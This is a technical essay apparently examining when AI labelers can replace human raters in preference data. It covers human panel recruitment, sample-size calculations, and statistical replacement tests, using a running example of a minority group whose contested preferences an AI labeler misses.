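Using several models does not necessarily help, because they may all miss the same dispute. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models gave more similar moral principles for their judgments than people did. On language and made-up claims, the models Mukherjee and colleagues tested agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with the people. The researchers estimate that, on these two criteria, even an unlimited panel of such models would track people's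 judgments slightly less well than another person would. On the checkable criterion, two models were enough to do better than another person.

Disagreement between AI judges may also be a poor sign that a prompt is contested. When Cao and colleagues examined pairs where AI judges chose different winners, the judges agreed 92% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Most of the answers may have been harmless, which would make agreement on harm easy. Still, a sorter that relies on disagreement between judges could send difficult factual questions to people and leave disputes about harm to the AI.

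### Facts and values in one prompt

The question about the widowed father is partly factual, such as whether he can safely climb stairs and what a care home costs, and partly moral, such as how much his daughter owes him. If the sorter labels the whole prompt objective, the AI labeler also decides the moral question, but if it labels the prompt contested, a vote among people may decide which medical claim is correct. Khurana and colleagues add that a prompt can be both unclear and open to different views. Asking the user for missing information would make the prompt clearer but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

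Whether a comparison is contested depends on the pair of answers as well as the prompt. If both answers recommend the care home and one gives the wrong price, people have no moral reason to disagree about which is better. If both are accurate and only one mentions religious duty, they may well disagree. It would make more sense to sort the questions a labeler has to answer, such as "Which answer gets the costs right?" and "Which gives better advice?" The AI labeler could then answer the first while people answered the second. But a single preference label has to combine both judgments, and how much each should count is also contested.

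### Counting the pairs that slip through

Suppose the developer in the group M example has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 20,000 are contested. A sorter flags 80% of the contested pairs and 10% of the others, and people label every pair it flags.

| Who labels them | Contested pairs | Uncontested pairs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 16,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| AI labeler | 4,000 | 72,000 | 76,000 |

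This example is optimistic. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, such a sorter would have an AUROC of about 0.93, while the best that Zhang and colleagues reached was 0.65. At 0.65, a sorter that found the same 16,000 contested pairs would produce about 49,000 false alarms instead of 8,000.

At the prices that Lee and colleagues estimated, a human label costs 61 cents more than an AI label, so the 8,000 false alarms waste about $4,900. The 4,000 missed pairs waste no money, but the labeler chooses A on all of them. The same sorter could find 95% of the contested pairs if the developer accepted a false-alarm rate of about 32%. It would then miss only 1,000 contested pairs, at an extra cost of roughly $12,400. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* similarly recommends treating a text as ambiguous unless its coders can rule out other defensible answers.

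The missed pairs have little effect on the averages. Over the 76,000 pairs the AI labels, its agreement with M is less than three points below its agreement with the majority.

How much M loses depends on which contested pairs the sorter misses. If it misses them at random, human labels for B still make up 22% of all labels on contested pairs, compared with 27.5% if people had labeled them all. The best-fitting reward gap rises from 0.97 to about 1.27, a fairly modest change. But the 4,000 missed pairs could instead be all the pairs about family duty, the subject M cares about most. The reward model would then train on no labels for B on that subject, however many it had on politics or humor. The sorter would still find 80% of contested pairs overall.

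The developer can look for such gaps by having people label a sample of the 76,000 pairs that the sorter passed to the AI. About 5% of those pairs are contested, so a sample of 500 should contain around 26. But if three randomly chosen users label each pair, 61% of the pairs will have no labeler from M.

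## Recruiting a human panel to check the AI labels

Choosing three users at random for each pair is a poor way to learn what group M prefers, because even a pair that gets a member of M usually gets only one, who may not be typical. A developer who wants to compare the AI labels with M's preferences has to seek out members of M. The people who label a sample of pairs for this comparison are called a human panel.

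### Designing the panel

The developer first has to decide whom the panel should represent. It could be the assistant's current users, the adults of one country, or everyone the assistant's answers affect. Current users are the easiest to reach. But if M's members find the advice useless and stop using the assistant, a panel of current users will understate how many people the labels serve badly.

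The developer then divides this population into strata, usually the groups it has decided to protect, and sets how many people to recruit from each. A random panel of 200 would include about 30 members of M. A stratified panel could have 100 members of M and 100 other people, which makes M's results more precise but overrepresents M. On contested pairs, where the AI labeler agrees with the majority 80% of the time and with M 30% of the time, this panel's average agreement would be 55%. To recover the pooled agreement of 72.5%, the developer counts each judgment from the majority 1.7 times and each judgment from M 0.3 times, but M's own agreement rate needs no weighting.

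Several members of each group should label the same pairs. Otherwise, M's lower agreement might only mean that its members received harder pairs. Using several people per pair also reduces noise within each group. On a contested pair, a single member of M picks answer A 30% of the time, which could make M appear to agree with the labeler. The majority of five members picks A 16% of the time, and the majority of 21 members less than 3%. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far groups of raters account for polarized ratings, found little improvement beyond about 20 raters per item, and some variability remained no matter how many took part. Testing each group separately with the method in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) requires at least three labels per item from every group.

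Each label should carry a code that identifies the rater without naming them. The codes show whether fifty labels for B came from fifty people or from three. They also let researchers invite the same people back. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years to judge new models.

Even a well-designed panel will find no disagreement if the two answers in each pair are too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave everyday prompts to 21 language models and collected sets of four answers from each. On average, only 15% of these sets included an answer that leaned towards religious or traditional values. When the researchers asked for four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. If both answers about the widowed father recommend a care home, M's members can't choose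 the answer they want, and their agreement with the AI labeler will look normal. The developer should therefore supplement the pairs sampled from the training data with some whose answers clearly differ.

### How existing datasets recruited and assigned people

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of DICES, the collection of safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analyzed. For the larger part, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of 990 chatbot conversations. For the smaller part, DICES-350, the researchers planned to recruit 120 Americans, with equal numbers in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Each participant rated all 350 conversations, which would take nearly 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes per conversation.

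For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) aimed for breadth instead, recruiting 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas to balance the world's regions and, where possible, men and women. Participants wrote their own prompts and scored up to four models' answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues later combined the two approaches in the Community Alignment dataset, whose participants judged answers to both shared prompts and their own.

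| | DICES-350 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 104 after quality checks | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Recruitment | US, with equal groups planned | UK and US census samples, regional quotas elsewhere | Five countries, with a balanced subset in each |
| What each person judged | Safety of the same 350 conversations | Answers to their own prompts | Answers to shared prompts and their own |
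| People per item | 104 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Only one person judged each set of answers in PRISM, so it is hard to separate differences between people from differences between their questions. If religious and secular participants seem to prefer different answers about family, that may be because they asked different questions. Occasionally several people asked nearly the same question. For example, fourteen participants, seven of them religious, asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when the context was the same.

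PRISM is better suited to showing how the choice of raters affects the people left out. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small panels from the data, found the model each panel rated highest, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 white participants tended to pick models that suited the whole population better than those picked by panels of 100 representative participants, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels. But non-white participants were worse off with the all-white panels' choices.

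DICES-350 shows what people disagree about much more directly, but it covers safety ratings of single replies instead of preference pairs. Quality checks also upset the panel's planned demographic balance. The researchers recruited 123 people and removed 19 for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell sincere disagreement from error, and a person who rates every conversation safe might sincerely think so. A developer should write the removal rules before seeing the labels, recruit extra people in each group, and report how many people were removed from each.

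### How many judgments a group needs

Suppose a developer wants to estimate M's 30% agreement with the AI labeler to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If every judgment is independent, the number needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. A proportional panel would need about 2,150 judgments to include 323 from a group that makes up 15% of the population. A stratified panel can collect the 323 from M directly.

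But judgments by the same person are not independent. A member of M who puts family duty first will probably reject the labeler's choice on most questions about parents. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that some raters were consistently stricter than others, and that these differences were larger than the real differences between the dialogues. Strictness matters less when people compare two answers, because it affects both, but a preference for long answers or a firm moral conviction still affects their choices across pairs.

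If each person judges m pairs and any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so M needs to supply about 937 judgments instead of 323. A proportional panel would need about 6,250 in total. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.1 and changes the number of pairs per person.

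| Pairs judged by each person | Judgments needed from M | Members of M needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 323 | 323 |
| 5 | 452 | 91 |
| 20 | 937 | 47 |
| 50 | 1,906 | 39 |
| 350 | 11,596 | 34 |

Asking the same people to judge more than about 20 pairs each adds little. The 23 Black raters in DICES-350 supplied 8,050 ratings, but under the same assumed correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to only about 224 independent ratings, enough to estimate a 30% rate to within 6 percentage points. That correlation is a guess. If it were 0.3, M would need to supply about 2,160 judgments at 20 pairs each, so a developer should estimate the correlation from a pilot, which requires identity codes.

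Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real data to measure the effect of this dependence. They simulated a comparison between a model that rated like the human raters and a copy with 30% of its ratings randomly altered, then asked how many human ratings it would take to tell the two apart. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the researchers ignored this, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but when they accounted for it, the smallest sufficient number they tried was 2,500. Most evaluations use three to five raters per item, but on DICES, tracking individuals raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100 for two of the eight measures.

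Having several people judge the same pair creates a similar dependence, because some pairs divide M more than others. If five members judge each pair and their judgments on it also have a correlation of 0.1, the total number of judgments needed rises from 937 to about 1,066, across about 213 pairs. A developer who only wants M's average agreement could save money by using more pairs and fewer people per pair, but would learn less about which pairs M disputes.

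All these figures count only judgments on contested pairs. Of the 76,000 pairs the sorter passed to the AI labeler, about one in 19 is contested, so M would have to judge nearly 18,000 randomly chosen pairs to supply 937 judgments on contested ones. Of the 24,000 pairs the sorter flagged, two in three are contested, so about 1,400 judgments would be enough. Measuring M's disagreement mostly on flagged pairs therefore takes fewer judgments, though the AI labeler has to label those pairs too for the test. A smaller sample from the other 76,000 is still necessary, because the disputes the sorter missed may concern different subjects.

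### Combinations of groups

The cost multiplies when the developer wants separate figures for combinations of traits, such as older women in M. The traits that Homan and colleagues recorded make 96 combinations. At 937 judgments per combination, a panel would need about 90,000 judgments. That would cost roughly $60,000 at Lee and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents per human label, which is more than the $46,000 or so that, at their prices, the AI labeler saves on 76,000 pairs.

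The people may also be impossible to find. Kirk and colleagues calculated that a sample of 300 people matched to the census should include 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. At that rate, a developer would have to screen about 17,000 people to find 47. Kirk's team tried to bring their samples closer to the census by dropping people from overrepresented demographic combinations. This left 243 people in the UK sample and 230 in the US sample, but it couldn't add any Asian women aged 45 to 54, because there were none to choose from.

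A developer can accept a margin of 10 points instead of 5 for combinations, which reduces the requirement to about 234 judgments from 12 people for each combination. It can also use a multilevel model, as Homan and colleagues did, to estimate the figure for each combination partly from the larger groups its members belong to. These estimates are steadier, but they move towards the averages of those groups, so a small combination with unusual preferences can look ordinary.

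### Agreement with whom?

DICES also includes safety labels from experts at the company that ran the study. These labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those cases the experts judged a conversation unsafe that the crowd considered safe. An AI labeler that always matched the crowd's majority would therefore have 100% agreement with humans if checked against the crowd, but 66% if checked against the experts.

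Jha found a similar split in MultiPref. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Both pools' labels still produced the same ranking of the six models that had written the answers, because reversals on individual pairs largely canceled out and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching pools would change the ranking 86% of the time. Even when the ranking is stable, the choice of pool matters to a developer training a reward model, because the reward model learns from the individual labels.

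Chance could explain much of the 9.2%. If all four people came from one population in which 82% preferred the same answer on each pair, the two pools would still pick opposite answers on about 9% of the pairs where both members of each pool agreed. Shuffling the four people between the pools would show how much of the difference is real, but Jha does not report such a test. The 2,885 pairs are also the clearer ones, about 28% of the dataset. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. Over all the pairs, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one counts a pool whose two members disagree.

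On pairs that the crowd and the experts labelled differently, Jha's three AI judges matched the crowd 40–46% of the time, the experts 33–34%, and neither in the remaining cases. Jha first suspected that noisy labels explained this lean towards the crowd, but withdrew that explanation because the judge least sensitive to answer order leaned the least.

The size of the lean is uncertain because there were only three judges and two people per pool. Even so, any agreement figure should come with a description of the people whose labels it is based on, including how the developer found, screened and paid them.

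### Raters who don't speak for their group

Paid raters can belong to a group and still differ from most of its members. Kirk and colleagues note that people who do online tasks tend to be younger, more educated and more active online than the public. All 6,584 eligible Prolific workers in Africa lived in South Africa, so "African" preferences in PRISM are largely those of English-speaking South Africans with time for online studies. Payment may also change what people choose. The researchers could not rule out that some participants picked an offensive model because it was more entertaining to talk to.

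Suppose the members of M who do paid online tasks are less religious than the rest, and only half of them prefer B. The panel would then put M's agreement with the AI labeler at 50% instead of 30%. Recruiting more of the same workers would shrink the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Weighting could help if the developer had recorded how religious people were and recruited enough of the most religious members. The developer could also ask the panel a few questions from a national survey and compare the answers with those of M's members in that survey. If the answers differ widely, recruiting through congregations or community organizations may reach people the platform misses.

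Raters may also let an AI make their choices. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models and warned that they wouldn't pay those who did, but used no technical means to stop them. They then inspected 100 pieces of participants' writing and judged that people had written all of them. This is some evidence that participants wrote their own prompts and comments in 2023, but the same check can't detect AI-made choices, because a click leaves no text to inspect.

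Even a little copying can make the check unreliable. If 20% of the panel's members from M copy an AI that always chooses A, M's measured agreement on contested pairs rises from 30% to 44%. If only about 7% copy, the error is 5 points, as large as the panel's margin of error. Removing everyone whose labels match the AI's would make the measured agreement too low, because some members of M sincerely prefer A. It is safer to have a randomly chosen part of the panel work under supervision, in person or by video. If M's agreement is 30% in those sessions and 44% among people working alone, the developer has good reason to suspect copying.

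## Testing statistically whether AI labels may replace human ones

Once the human panel has labeled its sample, the developer can use a replacement test to check whether the AI's labels match the panel's about as closely as another person's would. A fixed target such as 80% agreement is hard to defend, because people may agree with one another 95% of the time on one task and 60% on another.

### Leaving one person out

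Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of this kind for at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Applied to preference pairs, it has five steps:

1. Leave one person out of the panel.
2. For each pair, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the AI labeler and the share who agree with the person left out. Whichever has the larger share wins the pair, and a tie counts for both.
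3. Over all the pairs, calculate how often the AI labeler won or tied (ρ_AI) and how often the person did (ρ_person).
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_AI is greater than ρ_person − ε. The margin ε gives the AI labeler a head start because its labels are cheaper.
5. Do the same for everyone else, correct for the number of tests, and calculate the share of people the AI labeler beat. This share is the winning rate, and the labeler passes if it is at least one half.

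Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most. With a margin of 0.1, an AI labeler can do several percentage points worse than a person and still be counted as the better labeler.

The correction in the last step is necessary because every additional test is another chance to succeed by luck. The researchers use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of successes that are false. With a panel of three people, the AI labeler needs a p-value of at most 0.018 against each of two people, or at most 0.027 against each of the three, instead of the usual 0.05.

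The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compared two conversations and chose the better one. MT-Bench was the only dataset of preference pairs, but it is weak evidence against AI labelers because it had just three experts and 120 items, and most items had only two labels. The result for an item therefore usually depended on agreement with a single remaining expert.

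### The easiest person to beat

Suppose five people, four from the majority and one from group M, label 100 preference pairs. On 80 pairs, all five agree with the AI labeler. On the other 20, the four majority members choose answer A and the member of group M chooses B. The table compares an AI labeler that always chooses A on these 20 pairs with one that always chooses B, using a margin of 0.1.

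| Person left out | Labeler that always chooses A | Labeler that always chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member of M | Wins 20 pairs, ties 80 | Ties all 100 |
| Each member of the majority | Ties all 100 | Loses 20 pairs, ties 80 |
| Winning rate | 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |

The dissenter is the easiest person for a labeler that sides with the majority to beat. When she is left out, everyone who remains chose A on the contested pairs, so the labeler agrees with all of them there and she agrees with none. Her dissent therefore helps that labeler pass. A labeler that always shared her view would fail, because it would trail each member of the majority by 20 points.

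The effect remains when preferences are mixed, as real ones are. If each member of the majority chooses A 80% of the time and the member of M chooses it 30% of the time, as in the original example, the labeler that always chooses A wins about 57% of contested pairs against the member of M and about 13% against a member of the majority.

Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, when agreement means choosing the same answer, the best possible labeler always gives the majority's choice. It ties with a left-out person who agreed with the majority and beats one who didn't, because leaving that person out removes a vote from their own answer and none from the majority's. The AI labeler in the group M example comes very close to this, since it chooses A on every contested pair.

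The researchers designed the test for tasks where the panel's collective view approximates a correct answer, and they call for other methods when a task is inherently subjective. They also suggest adjustments to protect minority opinions, such as giving more weight to people from minority groups or to pairs on which one person raises a problem. In the example above, counting the member of M as four people would let the labeler that always chooses B pass, but the labeler that always chooses A would still pass. It gives the same labels as every member of the majority, so it ties with them whatever the weights, and it still beats the member of M.

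### Swapping one human label for the model's

The alternative annotator test also needs each person to have labeled many pairs, preferably at least 30, so a panel of many people who each label only a few pairs will not meet this condition. *STATe-of-Thoughts* had 288 people judge ten pairs of arguments each and found the winning rate uninformative. To pass, the model would have needed a p-value of about 0.004 or less against half of those people, using only ten pairs per person.

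Omar and colleagues, who include the three authors of the earlier test, developed AltRA-Test for such panels. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how much less people disagree than they would by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If two answers each receive half the labels overall, two people choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time. If real people disagree 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20. Alpha works with any number of people, even if they labeled different items, and on rating scales it can weight large differences more heavily than small ones.

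He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, had already used alpha to test replacement. They replaced each person's labels in turn with those of GPT-4o mini and checked whether alpha stayed about the same. The model passed on film ratings but not on judgments of whether politicians' statements were true. For the films, the prompt told the model to be "an average movie watcher". That suits a test of whether the model blends in, but it gives little reason to expect the model to show unusual tastes. Their method also needs the same people to label many items. They showed, too, that replacing one person changes alpha less as the panel grows. With 43 people judging political statements, even replacing one person's labels with random ones lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090.

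In AltRA-Test, the developer draws a random sample of items from the dataset, allowing repeats, and picks k human labels for each, usually three. A second version of the panel is identical except that the AI's label replaces one of the human labels on each item. The developer calculates alpha for both versions and repeats the process several hundred times, a procedure called bootstrapping. The AI labeler passes if the mixed panel's alpha, plus a margin, exceeds the human panel's in at least about 95% of the repetitions. The margin is

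ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

where R_h is the alpha of the human panel and c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the developer will accept, normally 0.1. The fraction k_c/k shrinks the margin for panels larger than k_c, the size used to choose c, because one replacement matters less in a larger panel.

On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, R_h is 0.20. With panels of three and c = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 3/3 × 0.80 = 0.08, so one AI label per panel may reduce alpha from 0.20 to just above 0.12. On a dataset about the intensity of loneliness, where R_h is 0.90, the margin is 0.01.

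The margin therefore widens as people disagree more. Omar and colleagues justify this by noting that people naturally agree less on subjective tasks. However, a loss of 0.08 is 40% of the human agreement on DICES, whereas a loss of 0.01 is about 1% of that on the loneliness ratings. The AI labeler gets the most room for error on the tasks where a minority is most likely to disagree. For their own test, Calderon and colleagues advise the opposite, choosing a smaller margin when people agree less. The two margins have different units, so one can't compare their sizes directly, but a developer should at least also report the result with a narrower margin.

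### Which models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every type of data, so there were 201 combinations of model and dataset. The models passed in 71 (35%) with the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments.

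There is good evidence that the test works when a correct answer exists. For one set of images, the researchers had reference labels, so they could compare the test's results with each model's accuracy. In 44 of 45 cases, the model passed when it was at least as accurate as the average person and failed when it was less accurate.

A pass is harder to interpret on contested prompts. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the AI's labels raised the panel's agreement. A labeler can do this by avoiding people's mistakes, which is welcome, or by always siding with the majority. Both kinds of labeler pass the test.

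The researchers simulated this problem with ten people split into two groups, from nine against one to five against five, each group with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when it made more errors than the people did. When the larger group dominated the panel, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it was more accurate about that group's answers than the group's own members. Omar and colleagues say the standard test is insufficient when the aim is to represent different perspectives.

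### Testing each group separately

Their main remedy is to run the test within each group. The developer compares members of M only with one another and replaces one of their labels with the AI's. The margin also depends only on how much M's members disagree with one another.

Omar and colleagues ran this test on DICES-350, dividing the human raters by age, education, gender and race into 13 overlapping groups. When all raters were pooled, four of 11 models passed: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Only Gemma, a small open-weight model, passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed in the group labeled Latinx in the dataset, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two others.

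This shows that a pooled pass can hide a failure in one group, but it is only modest evidence that the three models misjudge what Latino people find unsafe. All the failures were narrow, and a failure means the data did not show that the model was good enough, which is weaker than showing that it was worse. The Latinx group also had the highest agreement, with an alpha of 0.25, so its margin was slightly tighter than the other groups' margins. The bootstrap resamples conversations but not people, so the result applies only to the 22 Latino people in the study, and a different 22 might have reversed it. Brown and colleagues' finding of only small differences between demographic groups could still be right.

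Group-wise testing can also miss a serious problem if most pairs are uncontested. The next table shows the results of applying AltRA-Test to the original group M example, in which 20% of pairs are contested and the AI labeler always chooses A on those. The results assume that the developer shuffles the order of the answers, so that two people guessing would disagree half the time, and that there are enough pairs to make sampling error negligible.

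| Panel and pairs | Alpha with three people | Alpha with one AI label | Margin | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users, all pairs | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.04 | Passes |
| All users, contested pairs | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.08 | Passes |
| Members of M, all pairs | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Passes |
| Members of M, contested pairs | 0.16 | −0.21 | 0.08 | Fails |

On contested pairs, for instance, two members of M disagree 42% of the time, and the AI labeler disagrees with a member of M 70% of the time. A panel of two members and the AI has one comparison between people and two between a person and the AI, so the average disagreement is (42 + 70 + 70)/3 = 60.7%. Alpha is then 1 − 0.607/0.50, or −0.21.

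Over all the pairs, however, the labeler passes the test even among members of M. It agrees with them 78% of the time, while they agree with one another only 77% of the time, because people make careless mistakes on the uncontested pairs and the AI labeler in this example does not. Its reliability on those pairs offsets its disagreement with M on the contested ones. A developer therefore has to separate the groups, and separate the contested pairs from the uncontested ones, before running the test.

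### Looking for too much agreement

A second variant of AltRA-Test, the equivalence version, needs no group labels. The AI labeler fails if it changes alpha by more than the margin in either direction. This version uses a slightly larger c of 0.125, which gives a margin of 0.10. The labeler in the example fails because it raises alpha on contested pairs from 0.20 to 0.37.

A labeler can also fail the test because it makes fewer mistakes than people, so a failure doesn't prove that a minority has lost out. The equivalence version also needs much more data. In simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. The test measures only how much disagreement remains, so an AI labeler that chose B on a random 27.5% of contested pairs would leave alpha unchanged, even if none of those pairs concerned the family duties that M cares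 about.

On DICES, nine of the 11 models passed the alternative annotator test, four passed AltRA-Test, and two passed the equivalence test that He and colleagues proposed. No correct labels exist for these conversations, so nobody can say which test gave the right result. A developer should choose the test before seeing the results.

### When people hardly agree

If people's labels are close to random, an AI labeler that guesses can pass the test. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but passed between 62% and 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

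The formula for the margin supports a threshold of about that size. With panels of three, a labeler that guesses in the right overall proportions reduces alpha by two-thirds. When the human alpha is below about 0.13, this loss is smaller than the margin, so the guesser would pass if the test had unlimited items. With a realistic number of items, it usually still fails because the test also has to allow for sampling error. At a human alpha of 0.2, the loss would be 0.13 and the margin 0.08, so the guesser should fail.

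The recommendation rules out many of the cases that developers of AI assistants care about. The four datasets of preferences between generated images, web pages, voices or videos had alphas of 0.01 to 0.12. MultiPref, which compares pairs of written answers, had a higher alpha of 0.28. In DICES, the recommendation would exclude the results for eight of the 13 groups, because their alphas were below 0.2.

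It would also exclude the last row of the table above, the only one where the problem shows, because the members of M have an alpha of 0.16 there. They do share a preference on these pairs, since 70% of them choose B, but their alpha is low because the other 30% choose A. It makes sense to require an alpha of at least 0.2 only for trusting a pass. The danger with low agreement is that a bad labeler will pass, so a clear failure below 0.2 is still informative.

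### How many pairs, and how many attempts

A test has enough statistical power if a labeler that deserves to pass usually does. Models that passed AltRA-Test with 300 items often needed only about 100. In simulations with four possible labels, a model more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. But preference labels normally have only two possible values, which makes differences harder to detect. With two labels, the pass rate was 82% even with 200 items.

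A developer should therefore plan for more than 200 contested pairs. With the minimum of three labels from M on each, 200 pairs require 600 judgments from M alone. Using fewer pairs makes a good labeler more likely to fail, and a developer may then be tempted to keep trying until something passes. It doesn't make it much easier for a bad labeler to pass, since the worse models in the simulations passed less than 5% of the time at every sample size.

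Repeated attempts weaken the test by giving a model more chances to pass by luck. Luck may explain part of the increase from 71 passes to 95, because the second figure counts each model's best result from up to five prompts. If an inadequate labeler has a 5% chance of passing with each prompt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 23% chance of passing with at least one of five. The actual risk is probably much lower, because the inadequate models in the main simulation passed only about 1% of the time and attempts on the same items are not independent. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of pairs and running the final test on another.

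Testing many groups has the opposite effect if the labeler must pass in all of them. A good labeler with a 98% chance of passing in each of 13 groups would pass in all of them only 77% of the time, if the tests were independent. With an 88% chance in each, it would do so only 19% of the time. A developer who rejects every labeler with one narrow failure may reject all the good ones. The developer would do better to name the most important groups in advance and collect more labels from any group in which the labeler narrowly fails.

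### From a pass to a trained assistant

Neither Calderon's team nor Omar's trained an assistant on labels from the models that passed. Their tests compare labels on a sample of items, but if those labels lean slightly and consistently toward one kind of answer, training on them can make an assistant choose that kind consistently. A replacement test also can't detect mistakes that the AI labeler shares with the panel. If everyone on the panel overlooks the same false medical claim, a labeler that also overlooks it will look like a good replacement.

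Guerdan and colleagues warn that an AI judge can agree well with people's forced choices and still do badly at a later task, such as deciding which of a model's outputs to block. They didn't study preference training, but the warning applies there too, because a reward model depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

The tests also replace only some of the human raters, while a developer who switches to AI feedback usually replaces all of them. In AltRA-Test, two of the three labels on every item still come from people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' answers, replaces two human raters at once but keeps at least one person for verification. On the contested pairs in the group M example, answer B's share of the labels falls from 27.5% to 18.3% when the AI provides one label in three, and to zero when it provides them all.

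## Keeping human labels where people disagree

A developer who wants to preserve minority answers in the labels can keep paying people to label some of the data. The developer can use these human labels to measure the error in the AI labels or to train the reward model. Some of the best methods for using a small human-labeling budget well only measure the error, without changing the training labels.

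### Correcting an average with a small sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often members of group M prefer the more religious of two answers in pairs about family life. Asking them about every pair would cost too much, and the AI labeler's choices are unreliable. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to combine the two sources. The AI labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the gap between human and AI labels on that sample corrects the AI's average:

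θ = f_N + (y_n − f_n)

Here θ is the estimate, f_N is the AI labeler's average over the N pairs that only it labeled, and y_n and f_n are the human and AI averages over the n pairs that both labeled.

Suppose the AI labeler picks the religious answer on 20% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate sample of 200 pairs, members of M pick it 62% of the time and the AI labeler 22%. The AI's share is 40 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 40 points = 60%. This is slightly below 62% because the AI labeler picked the religious answer more often on the sample than on the 10,000 pairs, which suggests that the sample had a few more pairs than usual in which that answer was strong.

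The method makes no assumptions about how the AI labeler works. But as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains, both sets of pairs must come from the same source. A developer can't use human labels from unusually difficult pairs to correct the average for ordinary ones.

The correction can also make an estimate less precise. Suppose that, in the sample of 200, M's members and the AI both picked the religious answer on 40 pairs, M's members alone picked it on 84, and the AI alone on 4. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of error of 7.4 points, while the plain average of the 200 human labels has a margin of 6.7. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a number λ that sets how much the AI labels count:

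θ = y_n + λ(f_N − f_n)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, even if the AI labels are biased. The best value here is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 61% and a margin of 6.4 points.

That is a small gain, equivalent to having about 222 human labels instead of 200. If the AI's labels had a correlation of 0.9 with M's, instead of 0.32, the same 200 human labels would be as informative as nearly 1,000. If the AI labeler never picked the religious answer, f_N and f_n would both be zero and the AI labels would add nothing. The labeler in the group M example never picks it on contested pairs, so the developer would need as many human labels as before to measure M's preference there.

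### Sending people where the AI is wrong

A random sample would include few members of M, as with the human panel. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes Perspective-Driven Inference, which estimates a separate average for each group and collects more human labels from groups the AI predicts badly.

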